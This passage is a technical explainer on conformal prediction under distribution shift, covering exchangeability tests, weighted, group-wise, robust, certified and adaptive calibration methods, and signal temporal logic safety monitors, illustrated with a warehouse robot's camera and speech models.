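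An attacker can also tamper with the calibration set. In the earlier example with 99 recorded commands, replacing the five highest scores with zeros would lower the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the original 85th smallest. Coverage would fall from 90% to 85%, but the robot would otherwise behave normally.

### Betting against exchangeability

Since so many things can break the assumption, a robot's engineers need a way to notice that it has failed. A conformal test martingale does this by accumulating evidence over time. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the idea as gambling against the p-values, and Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give a version with simple bets:

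1. Each new example gets a conformal p-value, roughly the share of scores so far that are at least as high as its own, with ties broken at random. The example then joins the pool for the next comparison.
2. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before seeing each p-value, chooses ε = −1 (a bet on small values), ε = 1 (a bet on large ones) or ε = 0 (no bet).
3. The p-value p multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).

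If the examples are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The factor in step 3 then averages exactly 1 whatever the gambler chooses, so no strategy makes money in the long run. Growing wealth is therefore evidence that the examples are not exchangeable. If they are exchangeable, the probability that the wealth ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c, so an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely during the robot's whole working life.

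If half the lamps fail and every later score falls in the upper half of the earlier scores, the p-values lie between 0 and 0.5. A gambler with ε = −1 then multiplies her wealth by about 1.24 per example on average. Starting from 1, she reaches 100 after a little over 20 examples.

If nothing is wrong, the same bet loses about 4% per example. After 100 uneventful examples, the bettor's wealth is near 0.01, and a lamp failure would then take about 42 examples to detect. Prinster and colleagues reduce this loss with a strategy that spreads the wealth over all three bets and keeps moving some of it between them. Another solution is to discard old losses. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews two procedures that do this, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. Both can raise repeated false alarms over a long deployment, so their guarantees limit how often false alarms occur.

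The gambler may use only past p-values to choose a bet. *Betting on Moments* (2026) points out that a game that had to be fair to someone who could see all the raw data would be useless as a test, because the gambler's wealth could never change.

Step 1 is difficult for a robot when the nonconformity score compares the detector's box with the true box, because someone has to draw the true box before the p-value can be computed. An engineer who labels one randomly chosen frame per hour would learn of the lamp failure after about a day. A score based on the image alone, such as its brightness, needs no labels and responds within seconds, but it would raise an alarm just as readily if the floor were repainted.

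Prinster and colleagues run both kinds of martingale side by side. If the labelled martingale raises an alarm while the one based on inputs stays low, the inputs look the same but their relation to the right answers has changed. In the warehouse, this could happen if the staff began to use "clear" for a different manoeuvre, because the recordings would sound the same but the correct command would have changed.

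A martingale fed with consecutive video frames would raise an alarm even on a normal day. Bright frames follow bright frames, so a betting strategy can predict the next p-value from the last few, and the martingale grows. The alarm would be correct, since the frames aren't exchangeable, but the engineers would learn nothing from it. Sampling one frame an hour would still leave a pattern, because the frames get darker every evening. Using a single labelled frame from a random moment of each working day avoids both patterns, but detecting the failed lamps then takes about three weeks.

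## Methods that replace exchangeability with another assumption

An alarm from a martingale shows that exchangeability has failed, but the robot still has the wrong threshold. The surest repair is to label examples from the new conditions and recalibrate, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* did with 1,000 images. Labelling takes time, though, and the conditions may have changed again before the engineers finish. Several methods keep the old calibration data and replace exchangeability with an assumption that may be easier to meet:

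| Method | Assumption | What the engineers or the robot must know | Does a camera or microphone supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | Only the mix of inputs has changed | How much more common each input is now than in calibration | Partly, through unlabelled recordings |
| Group-wise | Examples within a group are still exchangeable | The group of the current input | Sometimes, but a clock or map is often more reliable |
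| Non-exchangeable | Highly weighted examples resemble the new one | Which examples are most relevant | No, but time stamps and locations help |
| Robust | The shift stays below a limit | The limit | No |
| Certified | Nobody alters an input by more than a set amount | The amount | No |
| Adaptive | None about the data | Whether each earlier prediction was wrong | Only indirectly |

Most experiments with these methods use prices, sensor readings or image classes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* comes closest to a recent test on a detector. It recalibrates by weather, which is a form of group-wise calibration. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply any of these methods to transcripts.

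### Weighting the calibration examples

If night images are more common now than in the calibration set, each night image in that set should count for more. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, turn this idea into a guarantee. The weight of an input x is the ratio of two densities, which measure how common such inputs are:

w(x) = density of x in operation / density of x in the calibration data

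The threshold then follows in three steps:

1. Compute the weights of all calibration examples and of the new input, and divide them by their sum so that they add up to 1.
2. Assign the new input's share to an infinite score, because its true score is unknown.
3. Go up the sorted scores, adding the shares, and stop when the sum reaches 1−α. The score at that point is the threshold.

Suppose the warehouse robot has 800 day images and 200 night images for calibration, and half of its working hours are now dark. Each day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each night image gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each group has a total weight of 500. On a night shift, the day images get a weight of zero and the threshold is calculated from the 200 night images alone.

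Coverage is again at least 1−α on average if three conditions hold. The relation between inputs and correct answers must be the same in deployment as in calibration, every kind of input that occurs in deployment must have been possible in the calibration data, and the deployment distribution must not depend on the calibration data. The third condition fails when a robot's margins influence its route. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses weighted methods for such feedback.

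Weighting makes the true coverage vary more from one calibration set to another, because a few heavily weighted examples carry less information than many equally weighted ones. A common rule of thumb for the equivalent number of equally weighted examples is (Σw)² / Σw². For the robot that spends half its hours in the dark, this gives 640 instead of 1,000.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. They created a shift by resampling the test data. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted examples over 5,000 random splits, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

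### Why the density ratio is hard to estimate for images

In that experiment, the researchers knew the true ratio because they had created the shift. A robot's engineers have to estimate it, for example by training a classifier to tell calibration images from new, unlabelled ones. If the classifier gives an image a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1−p). A constant factor in the weights makes no difference, because step 1 divides it out. The classifier needs only images from the camera. On the wing data, two such classifiers both gave 91.0% coverage.

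But a camera frame has millions of values, compared with five variables in the wing data. After someone repaints the warehouse floor, a classifier can distinguish almost every new image from the calibration images by the floor alone. If it gives each of the 1,000 calibration images a probability of 0.001 of being new, and the current frame 0.999, the weights are about 0.001 and 999. The infinite score then has 99.9% of the total weight, so the robot has to treat the whole image as a possible person and would stop, although the detector may work as well as before.

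Limiting the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, as Tibshirani and colleagues did for one of their classifiers, doesn't help here because the infinite score would still have about 91% of the weight. With α = 0.1, a weight above 10% makes the threshold infinite.

This result is at least cautious. A classifier that misses a relevant change is more dangerous, because it gives every image a similar weight and the threshold hardly changes. If the calibration set contains no foggy images, calculating the correct ratio for fog requires dividing by zero, and the guarantee doesn't apply. An imperfect classifier can still return an ordinary-looking number, and the robot would then use margins calibrated on clear images while operating in fog. More unlabelled images can't fix this, since they don't show how large the detector's errors are in fog.

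The estimate is much easier if a simple variable explains the change. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if this variable's distribution has shifted but the images for each of its values look as before, the ratio for the variable can replace the ratio for whole images. In the day and night example, the engineers only need the share of working hours in the dark. In a loading bay where people appear more often than in the calibration images, the variable is the class, which the robot can't observe directly.

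Newer work tries to avoid estimating a likelihood ratio over whole images. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) uses a regression whose optimality conditions ensure coverage under the new distribution. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) compares the distributions of nonconformity scores and uses unlabelled data to reweight the calibration examples. This comparison is simpler because each score is a single number, but the bounds apply to the coverage gap averaged over all target coverage levels, so the gap at the 90% level a robot needs could be larger.

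A new camera or microphone changes every input at once. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) addresses coverage after a change in sensors or signal processing. It notes that methods for translating between two kinds of data are usually designed for accuracy rather than coverage.

### A threshold for each recognisable group

The engineers can calibrate day and night images separately instead of weighting the night images. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction, and the separate thresholds for each class were an example of it. The robot identifies which group the current input belongs to and uses that group's threshold. If the examples within each group are exchangeable, coverage is at least 1−α in every group, and therefore for any mixture of groups.

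This requires much less knowledge than a density ratio does, but the robot has to recognise the group at run time. A clock and the state of the light switches may be enough to identify the lighting conditions, and the robot's map shows which aisle it is in. For speech, a worker could log in at the start of a shift. Recognising the group from the sensor data itself is less reliable; the camera-based weather estimators, for example, missed fog.

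Suppose the night threshold fails for 10% of people at night, and the day threshold would fail for 40% of them. If a light sensor mistakes one night frame in ten for a day frame, the error at night is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%

The engineers can account for the sensor's mistakes by sorting the calibration images by the sensor's reading instead of the true time of day. Coverage then holds for each reading as long as the mistakes are as common as they were in calibration. On a night shift, however, every frame that the sensor labels "day" is mislabeled, whereas most frames with that label in the calibration set were taken during the day.

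The number of groups also grows quickly when conditions are combined. Six kinds of lighting in three parts of the warehouse make 18 groups, and an error level of 0.01 requires at least 99 examples in each, or 1,782 in total.

When the group is unknown, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* estimates it with a domain classifier. In the test with 26 domains, all three of its algorithms reached the coverage target for every mixture and avoided the overcoverage that a worst-case threshold causes. However, all the test domains were known in advance, and a domain classifier cannot correctly classify data from a warehouse unlike any of them.

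Some groups have no obvious name, such as "images that this model finds hard". *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports coverage separately for hard and easy examples. With 10% shifted samples, ordinary conformal prediction had 90.0% coverage overall but only 46.5% on the hard examples. On the same hard examples, three audited variants reached between 86.8% and 92.8%, and retraining reached 69.7%. The audited variants' sets for hard examples contained four to five classes, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary method. That may be acceptable for a robot that can slow down whenever the set is large.

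### Fixed weights and a bounded loss of coverage

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) also weights the calibration examples, but engineers choose the weights in advance instead of estimating them. Each weight is between 0 and 1, and examples that probably resemble the next input get higher weights. For gradual drift, the weights can shrink with age. The latest example gets ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, with ρ slightly below 1. In a warehouse, recordings from the robot's current aisle could get higher weights than recordings from elsewhere.

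The infinite score gets a weight of 1. After dividing all the weights by their sum, the engineers find the threshold as in the other weighted method. The new guarantee is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ × dᵢ

where w̃ᵢ is the share of example i. The distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all the scores changes if example i and the new example trade places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For exchangeable data, every dᵢ is zero and the full coverage returns, whatever the weights. The other weighted method lacks this safety net, because a wrong estimate of the ratio can spoil its guarantee even when nothing has shifted.

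For independent examples, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new one. Two cases show what this means with ρ = 0.99:

- **Gradual drift.** If the distribution moves by at most ε with each example, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1−ρ). For ε = 0.0001, this is 2 percentage points. For ε = 0.001, it is 20 points, which makes a 90% target nearly meaningless.
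- **A sudden change k examples ago.** The loss is at most ρᵏ. It can be as high as 37 points after 100 labelled examples and falls below 5 points after about 300.

A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old data faster, but it leaves fewer examples to support the threshold. The infinite score has at least 1−ρ of the total weight, so a finite threshold requires ρ above 0.9 for an error level of 0.1, and above 0.99 for an error level of 0.01. The loss in coverage also adds to the error level. A loss of two percentage points raises a 10% error level to 12%, but it raises a 1% level to 3%, three times the error that the engineers had accepted for "stop".

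Barber and colleagues tested ρ = 0.99 on simulated data and on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. They compared ordinary conformal prediction with two weighted versions, one of which also gave recent data more weight when fitting the model. The target was 90%:

| Data | Ordinary | Weighted scores | Weighted scores and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no change | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
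| Simulated, two sudden changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulated, gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity, original order | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

The ordinary method worked as expected on the shuffled records, which are exchangeable. With the records in their original order, it lost coverage for a long period in the middle, when the transfers were harder to predict. These results depend on regularly receiving correct answers, since the researchers refitted the model at every time step and knew the outcome of each earlier step. A robot's detector gets correct answers only if someone labels its images.

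The robot also can't compute the bound, because the distances are unknown. Barber and colleagues think a qualitative idea of the drift is usually enough to choose the weights. They accept that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for an input from a distribution unlike any in the data. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to graded losses, such as the share of people that a detector misses.

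### A known limit on the shift

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, assume that the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is at most ε. They use the method to predict whether a robot will satisfy a rule written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements over time, but it applies to any nonconformity score. Their theory covers a family of distances called f-divergences, and total variation gives the simplest formula. With K calibration scores, the threshold is the

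⌈(K+1)(1−α+ε)⌉-th smallest score

For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the robot calibrates as if its error level were 0.05, so with 999 scores it uses the 950th smallest instead of the 900th. In the old conditions, the true answer's score is within this threshold with a probability of at least 95%. A total variation distance of 0.05 means that no event's probability has changed by more than 5 percentage points, so in the new conditions the probability is still at least 90%.

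If ε is at least as large as α, the threshold is infinite. With an error level of 0.01 for "stop", the threshold can therefore be finite only for shifts smaller than 0.01. Below this limit, the calibration set must contain at least (1−α+ε)/(α−ε) examples, a number that increases with ε. With α = 0.1, that is 19 examples for ε = 0.05 and 99 for ε = 0.09.

Real shifts can easily exceed these values. In the earlier example, the error rose from 10% to 30% when the robot worked only at night. This 20-point change means that the distance between the score distributions was at least 0.20, so no finite threshold could have kept the error at 10% under this method. In Dolgov's spacecraft experiment, coverage fell from 90% on synthetic images to at most 38% on photographs in diffuse light, which implies a distance of at least 0.52.

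Zhao and colleagues ran two simulated experiments, both with a target of 80%. The first used the altitude of an F-16. The random noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration flights and 3.5 feet in test flights. With ε = 0.142, the robust version of their direct method reached the target over 50 repetitions, but the uncorrected version did not. A more cautious method that checks each part of the rule separately reached 80% even without the correction.

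In the second experiment, which is closer to the warehouse case, a simulated Franka robot arm had to carry a box past a human inspector without exceeding a speed limit near the person. The deployment shift moved the 20-centimetre-wide square of starting positions by one centimetre in each direction. The estimated shift in the scores was 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the more cautious one, whose coverage exceeded the target. Zhao and colleagues show the coverage of individual repetitions as histograms and don't give averages.

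A shift of one centimetre is tiny for a working robot, but it uses up much of the allowance. The old and new squares of starting positions overlap by 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of their area, so their total variation distance is 0.0975. The distance between the score distributions is at most 0.0975, and it can be smaller because different starting positions can lead to the same score.

The main practical difficulty is finding ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by comparing 800 calibration trajectories with 800 deployment trajectories whose outcomes they knew. They did this only to validate their method, and suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter in practice. A warehouse team with 800 labelled examples from the new conditions could calibrate on those instead. Without such examples, the guarantee depends on a guess at ε that can't be confirmed from the camera or microphone data.

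### Certificates against small changes to an input

An attacker who alters an image can lower coverage even if the original image came from the same distribution as the calibration set. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) guarantees coverage for every altered version of an input within a chosen distance r of the original. This distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

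Their method works on an image classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image with random noise and score each possible class on every copy.
2. Accept a class if a large enough share of the copies has a score above a cut-off. Calibration on unaltered images sets the share and the cut-off so that coverage is at least 1−α.
3. Calculate how far this share could fall if someone changed the image by up to r, and lower the required share accordingly.

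The calculation is possible because averaging over noise limits the effect of a small change. If the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 2r, for example, a share of 70% can't fall below about 51%. If the set for the clean image contains the true class, the set for the altered image must contain it too.

Earlier methods needed around 10,000 noisy copies per image and calculated a certificate for each calibration or test image. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method needs about 150 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and a single certificate. With a camera that records 30 frames per second, 150 copies per frame would still require 4,500 network runs per second. Their experiments classify images, and an object detector would also need a certificate for the positions of its boxes and for people it fails to detect.

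The designer chooses the radius r, and the certificate suits small, deliberate changes better than bad lighting. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and r is 0.5, brightening all six million colour values of a high-definition frame by 0.01 changes the image by 0.01 × √6,000,000, or about 24, which is far more than r. The method still requires the clean images to be exchangeable, so a certified classifier can lose coverage in a new building even without an attack.

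### Adjusting the error level after each mistake

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't try to describe the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the error level whenever the right answer arrives:

α_new = α_old + γ × (α − error)

Here α is the fixed target, γ is the step size, and "error" is 1 if the last prediction set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.02, the working level falls by 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 after an error and rises by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 after a success. A lower level makes the next set larger. One error lowers the level as much as nine successes raise it, so the level settles where about one prediction in ten is wrong.

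The working level can't drift away. Once it is below zero, the set contains everything, the next prediction can't be wrong, and the level rises again. The reverse happens above 1. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1+γ, and adding up all the updates gives the long-run bound. After T predictions, the share of errors differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting level. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, this is 46/T. After 1,000 predictions, the error rate is between 5.4% and 14.6%, and it approaches 10% as T grows. The bound needs no assumption about the data and would hold even against an attacker.

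But this guarantee covers only long-run averages, and a person can be hurt during a short run of errors. Starting from a working level of 0.1, the robot can make six errors in a row before the level drops below zero. After 200 predictions without an error, the level has risen to 0.5, and the margins cover only about half of the reference scores. If the robot then turns into a crowded aisle, it can make 28 errors in a row, which is nearly a second of video. The guarantee still holds because the quiet period had fewer errors than the target allows.

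A larger step shortens such runs but makes the margins jump between very wide and very narrow. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of share prices. They examined 12 stocks and showed four for which a fixed error level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to 90% coverage over two-year windows. In theory, the best step depends on how quickly the ideal error level changes, which nobody knows beforehand. The follow-up paper *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds that much of the original theory assumes a fixed set of reference scores, although recent scores are more useful under a shift.

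*Green SARC* (2026) used a step of 0.02 in software that limits the running costs of AI agents. After calibration on short conversations, a fixed threshold covered 98.8% of long ones. The adaptive method lowered coverage to the 90% target, which avoided rejecting work unnecessarily. For a robot among people, the same adjustment would mean deliberately accepting more errors because the detector had been doing well, so engineers may prefer to let the allowed error rate fall below its target but never rise above it.

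### Where the right answers could come from

Adaptive conformal inference requires feedback on whether each prediction was wrong. In the volatility test, this feedback came from market data a day later. A robot could sometimes get it from a later view, because the detector's box usually becomes more accurate as the robot approaches a worker. Software can use the robot's known motion to project the later box back into an earlier frame and check whether the earlier margins were wide enough, although the worker may have moved in the meantime.

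The answer arrives late, and if the delay is two seconds at 30 frames per second, the robot makes 60 more predictions before an error has any effect. The proof of the long-run bound still holds with a delay of d predictions, but the limit grows from 46/T to (46 + d)/T, because up to d errors may not yet have taken effect when the working level reaches zero. For d = 60 and T = 1,000, the error rate could be almost 11 percentage points from its target.

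Missing answers are a bigger problem than late ones. If the detector never finds a worker, the software has no later box to check against and records no error. Suppose later views reveal only half of the robot's errors and the robot counts the rest as successes. The update then narrows the margins until the observed error rate is 10%, which makes the true rate 20%. The margins narrow further if the robot overlooks more errors.

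For speech, the speaker can tell the robot whether its prediction was right. If the robot announces "going to bay four" and the worker replies "no, fourteen", the system can record both the error and the correct command. Silence is harder to interpret, since the worker may have walked away or not heard the announcement. The robot could require the worker to confirm by voice or button, which gives feedback on every delivery but slows the work.

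The command "stop" is too rare for this method. A worker who repeats it or presses the emergency button clearly signals a miss, but the warehouse in the earlier example has only five real "stops" a day. With a target of 0.01 and a step of 0.02, a single miss lowers the working level from 0.01 to −0.0098. The robot would then have to treat every sound as a possible "stop" until 49 more "stop" commands had raised the level to zero, which takes about ten days. With a smaller step, the method avoids this but responds to a real change only after many more missed "stops".

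Labelling randomly chosen frames avoids the bias of later views, because a person also marks the workers the detector missed. But with one label an hour, the robot adapts slowly. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% at nightfall, the working level falls by about 0.004 per label at first. Falling from 0.1 to 0.05 would take more than twelve hours, so the night shift would end first.

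## From model guarantees to the safety of the robot

Each guarantee so far limits the errors of one model, usually for one frame or one command at a time. The warehouse robot runs two models, and at 30 frames per second its detector processes 864,000 frames in an eight-hour shift. The warehouse owner needs to know how likely the robot is to endanger someone during that shift.

### Adding up errors

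Suppose a worker steps into the robot's path and shouts "stop". In such situations, the robot's corrected box fails to contain the worker with probability at most α₁ = 0.05, and its command set omits "stop" with probability at most α₂ = 0.01. The probability of at least one of these errors is then at most α₁ + α₂ = 0.06. This bound holds however the errors depend on each other, as with the four sides of a box.

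Independence does matter if either model alone could prevent the accident, because the robot then hits the worker only if both fail. Multiplying the error levels gives 0.0005, or one in 2,000, but this is valid only if the errors are independent. They may not be, since a passing forklift can hide the worker and drown out the shout at the same moment. Without evidence of independence, the engineers can claim only the smaller of the two limits, 0.01.

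Adding error levels in the same way over many frames gives a useless bound. With an error level of 0.1 per frame, the sum reaches 1 after ten frames, or a third of a second. Keeping the probability of any failure during a shift below 10% would require an error level of about one in 8.6 million per frame, which takes about 8.6 million calibration examples.

The probability that a shift contains an error depends on how the errors cluster. A 90% guarantee per frame can hold whether all the errors fall in one shift in ten or are spread so that nearly every shift contains one.

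### One score for a whole run

The failure alarm for the two-armed robot avoided this problem by calibrating on the worst score of each run. The warehouse engineers can do the same for the distance to the nearest person:

1. Record n runs under the robot's own control, and measure the true distance in every frame with a separate tracking system.
2. For each run, keep only the largest amount by which the robot overestimated the distance. A missed person counts as an infinite error.
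3. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these n worst errors as the limit C.

With 99 two-minute runs and α = 0.1, C is the 90th smallest of the runs' worst errors. If C is 0.6 metres, then with a probability of at least 90%, the robot will never overestimate the distance by more than 0.6 metres during a new run. The frames within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. Calibrating each of the 3,600 frames separately and adding up the error probabilities would require at least 35,999 runs, whereas the worst-score method needs only nine. However, one bad frame can determine the score of a whole run.

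A shift contains 240 two-minute runs, so the error probabilities add up again. To keep the error limit for the whole shift at 10%, the engineers need an error level of 0.1/240 per run and at least 2,399 runs, which is about 80 hours of recordings. Alternatively, they can treat each shift as one example and record at least nine shifts, which takes 72 hours, so dividing the time differently saves little recording.

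If errors are large only in certain places or at certain speeds, a single limit for the whole run is larger than necessary elsewhere. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate a separate limit for each region of the system's state, such as a range of positions and speeds. A run's score for a region is its largest perception error in that region. They divide the total error level among a handful of regions instead of thousands of frames. The warehouse team could allow 0.02 in bright aisles, 0.03 in the loading bay and 0.05 in dark aisles. The bright aisles would then need at least 49 runs.

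Geng and colleagues choose the boundaries and error levels with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions. This tends to give tighter limits in regions that the system visits often or early in a run, because early errors have more time to grow. The final limits need calibration runs that the algorithm has not used. Otherwise, it could fit the regions to those runs and make the limits too small.

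A reachability analysis then uses these limits to compute every state the system could reach if its perception errors stay within them. If none of these states is a collision, a new run is safe with a probability of at least 1−α. Geng and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car with a camera and on a tenth-scale racing car with a laser sensor, and obtained much smaller reachable sets than with limits that vary over time. However, the analysis requires known equations of motion, which don't exist for people such as warehouse workers.

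### Safety rules in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses rules over time as formulas that a program can evaluate. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest person, the rule "the robot is always at least one metre from a person" becomes, for the next five seconds,

G_[0,5] (d ≥ 1)

G means "always" and F means "eventually". A rule for speech could be G_[0,5] (stop → F_[0,2] (v ≤ 0.01)), which requires the robot's speed v to fall to almost zero within two seconds of anyone saying "stop".

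A formula also has a robustness, a number that shows by how much a run satisfies or breaks the rule. For the distance rule, it is

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 1)

If the distances during the five seconds are 3.0, 1.9, 1.4 and 2.2 metres, the robustness is 0.4. If the smallest distance is 0.8 metres, the robustness is −0.2 and the robot has broken the rule. "Always" and "and" take the smallest value of their parts, while "eventually" and "or" take the largest.

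This rule can use the limit C from the previous calibration. If the robot's distance estimate stays above 1.6 metres and C is 0.6 metres, the true distance stays above one metre, unless the run is among the 10% in which the error may exceed C. But a monitor that checks only the current distance may raise its alarm too late for the robot to brake.

### Predicting a violation

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) describes two monitors that use an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, to predict the system's next states from its past ones.

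The direct monitor calibrates the robustness itself. For each calibration run, the nonconformity score is the predicted robustness minus the true one, so a high score means the prediction was too optimistic. The limit C is again the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest score, where δ is the error level. In operation, the monitor subtracts C from the predicted robustness and raises an alarm if the result is not positive. Suppose C is 0.5 metres. If the LSTM predicts a smallest distance of 1.7 metres, the predicted robustness is 0.7, the result is 0.2, and the monitor lets the robot continue. If it predicts 1.4 metres, the predicted robustness is 0.4, the result is −0.1, and the monitor raises an alarm.

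The indirect monitor calibrates the predicted states by drawing a ball around each one, large enough to contain the true state. It then computes the worst robustness possible with every state inside its ball. Engineers can see when a violation might occur, and in which part of a long formula. But the monitor has to divide δ by the number of future steps, which makes the balls larger and requires more data.

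Lindemann and colleagues tested both monitors on a simulated F-16 during a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The rule required the aircraft to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. With δ = 0.05, the indirect monitor needs at least 3,999 calibration flights. It had 5,680, so its limit at every step was the largest error among them. In 100 test flights, neither monitor passed a flight that then broke the rule, and the indirect monitor was the more cautious of the two. The direct monitor's limit C held in 96 of them, close to the expected 95.

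The second experiment used two neural controllers that steered a car through a long left turn in the CARLA simulator. Because CARLA runs in real time, there were only 200 calibration runs per controller, far too few for the indirect monitor. This table shows the direct monitor's results in 100 test runs per controller:

| Rule | Controller | Limit C held | Passed but broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
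| Stay within 2.25 of the lane centre | Imitation learning | 95 | 1 |
| Stay within 2.25 of the lane centre | Control barrier function | 95 | 0 |
| Return quickly after drifting 1.25 or more | Imitation learning | 98 | 1 |
| Return quickly after drifting 1.25 or more | Control barrier function | 92 | 2 |

The 92 is below the 95% target, but chance could explain a gap of this size. A low score in the last column does not by itself show that a monitor works well, because a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would score zero, the best possible score.

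The task in these experiments was easier than it would be in the warehouse because the monitors received the true altitude or lane position, without a camera's errors, and made only one prediction per run, at a fixed time. A monitor that repeats its check every tenth of a second has many more chances to be wrong. As before, the remedy is to use the largest score over all the checks in a run.

The guarantee covers all runs together, including the safe ones, so it has the same gap that average coverage left for "stop". If only 1% of runs are dangerous, δ = 0.05 allows the limit to fail in every one of them. The monitor could then meet its guarantee without raising any necessary alarm.

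### Limiting missed alarms

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) closes this gap by calibrating only on unsafe cases. This is the same class-conditional calibration as for "stop", but the class is now "unsafe". The engineers first define a safety score, for example the robot's smallest distance to a person in the next five seconds, and call a situation unsafe if the true score falls below one metre. They then collect situations that turned out to be unsafe and record the score the robot had predicted for each.

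If 49 unsafe situations have been recorded and the highest predicted distance among them is 2.3 metres, the robot raises an alarm whenever it predicts 2.3 metres or less. The alarm misses a new unsafe situation only if its predicted distance is higher than in all 49 earlier ones. By the same rank argument as for coverage, this has a probability of at most 1/50, or 2%, if the situations are exchangeable.

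The minimum number of unsafe cases is the same as for coverage, so limiting missed alarms to 5% requires at least 19. Luo and colleagues recommend about 1.5 times the minimum, or roughly 30. They compare this favourably with methods that guarantee the limit for one particular calibration set, which need about 600 cases under the standard formula for a 5% limit with 95% confidence. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because 59 cases are enough for the same claim if a fixed alarm rule catches every one of them in an independent test.

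They tested the method on recorded traffic from the nuScenes and Lyft datasets, using an existing program to predict the paths of other vehicles. They counted a situation as unsafe if another road user came too close, by a measure that gives more weight to those ahead. Each calibration set contained only about 50 to 70 unsafe cases. Over 100 random splits, the rate of missed alarms stayed within the theoretical bound, and on nuScenes the system raised false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations.

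In a second test, the system predicted whether a robot gripper would fail to pick up an object. With a 5% limit on missed failures, it missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms for 11% of the successful grasps. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% and raised false alarms for 4%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the predicted score with random noise, the missed alarms stayed within the limit but the system raised a false alarm in at least 90% of safe cases, so the quality of the predictor affected only the false alarm rate.

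If the warehouse robot meets 1,000 situations a day and two are unsafe, even a false-alarm rate of 1% gives about ten false alarms for every two correct ones. This is tolerable if the alarm only slows the robot down.

The limit applies to each unsafe situation separately, so failures can coincide. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to one driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. A hundred robots with the same detector could all miss people if the lamps failed one evening. In the Lyft test with a 4% limit, the miss rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. Luo and colleagues consider this low enough to rule out strong clustering, but they used only one path from each traffic scene, which removes much of the clustering a fleet would experience.

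Unsafe cases are also difficult to collect, because they have to show what happens without an alarm, and testing this by driving a robot at people would be unacceptable. The engineers could use a dummy on a moving platform if it looks and moves enough like a worker. A simulator is cheaper, but in Dolgov's spacecraft experiment, synthetic images led to far too much confidence.

### Camera monitors for changing rules

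Each time a warehouse changes its rules, the direct monitor of Lindemann and colleagues can keep its LSTM but needs a new limit C. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that need only one calibration for a whole family of rules. These monitors also work from camera images and never receive the true distances.

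The engineers first choose a list of simple statements about the recent past, such as "the robot has been at least one metre from every person for the last two seconds" or "the robot has been slower than 0.5 metres per second at some point in the last second". A network estimates the robustness of each statement from the images. The monitor can then evaluate any rule that joins these statements with "and" and "or", by taking the smallest estimate for "and" and the largest for "or".

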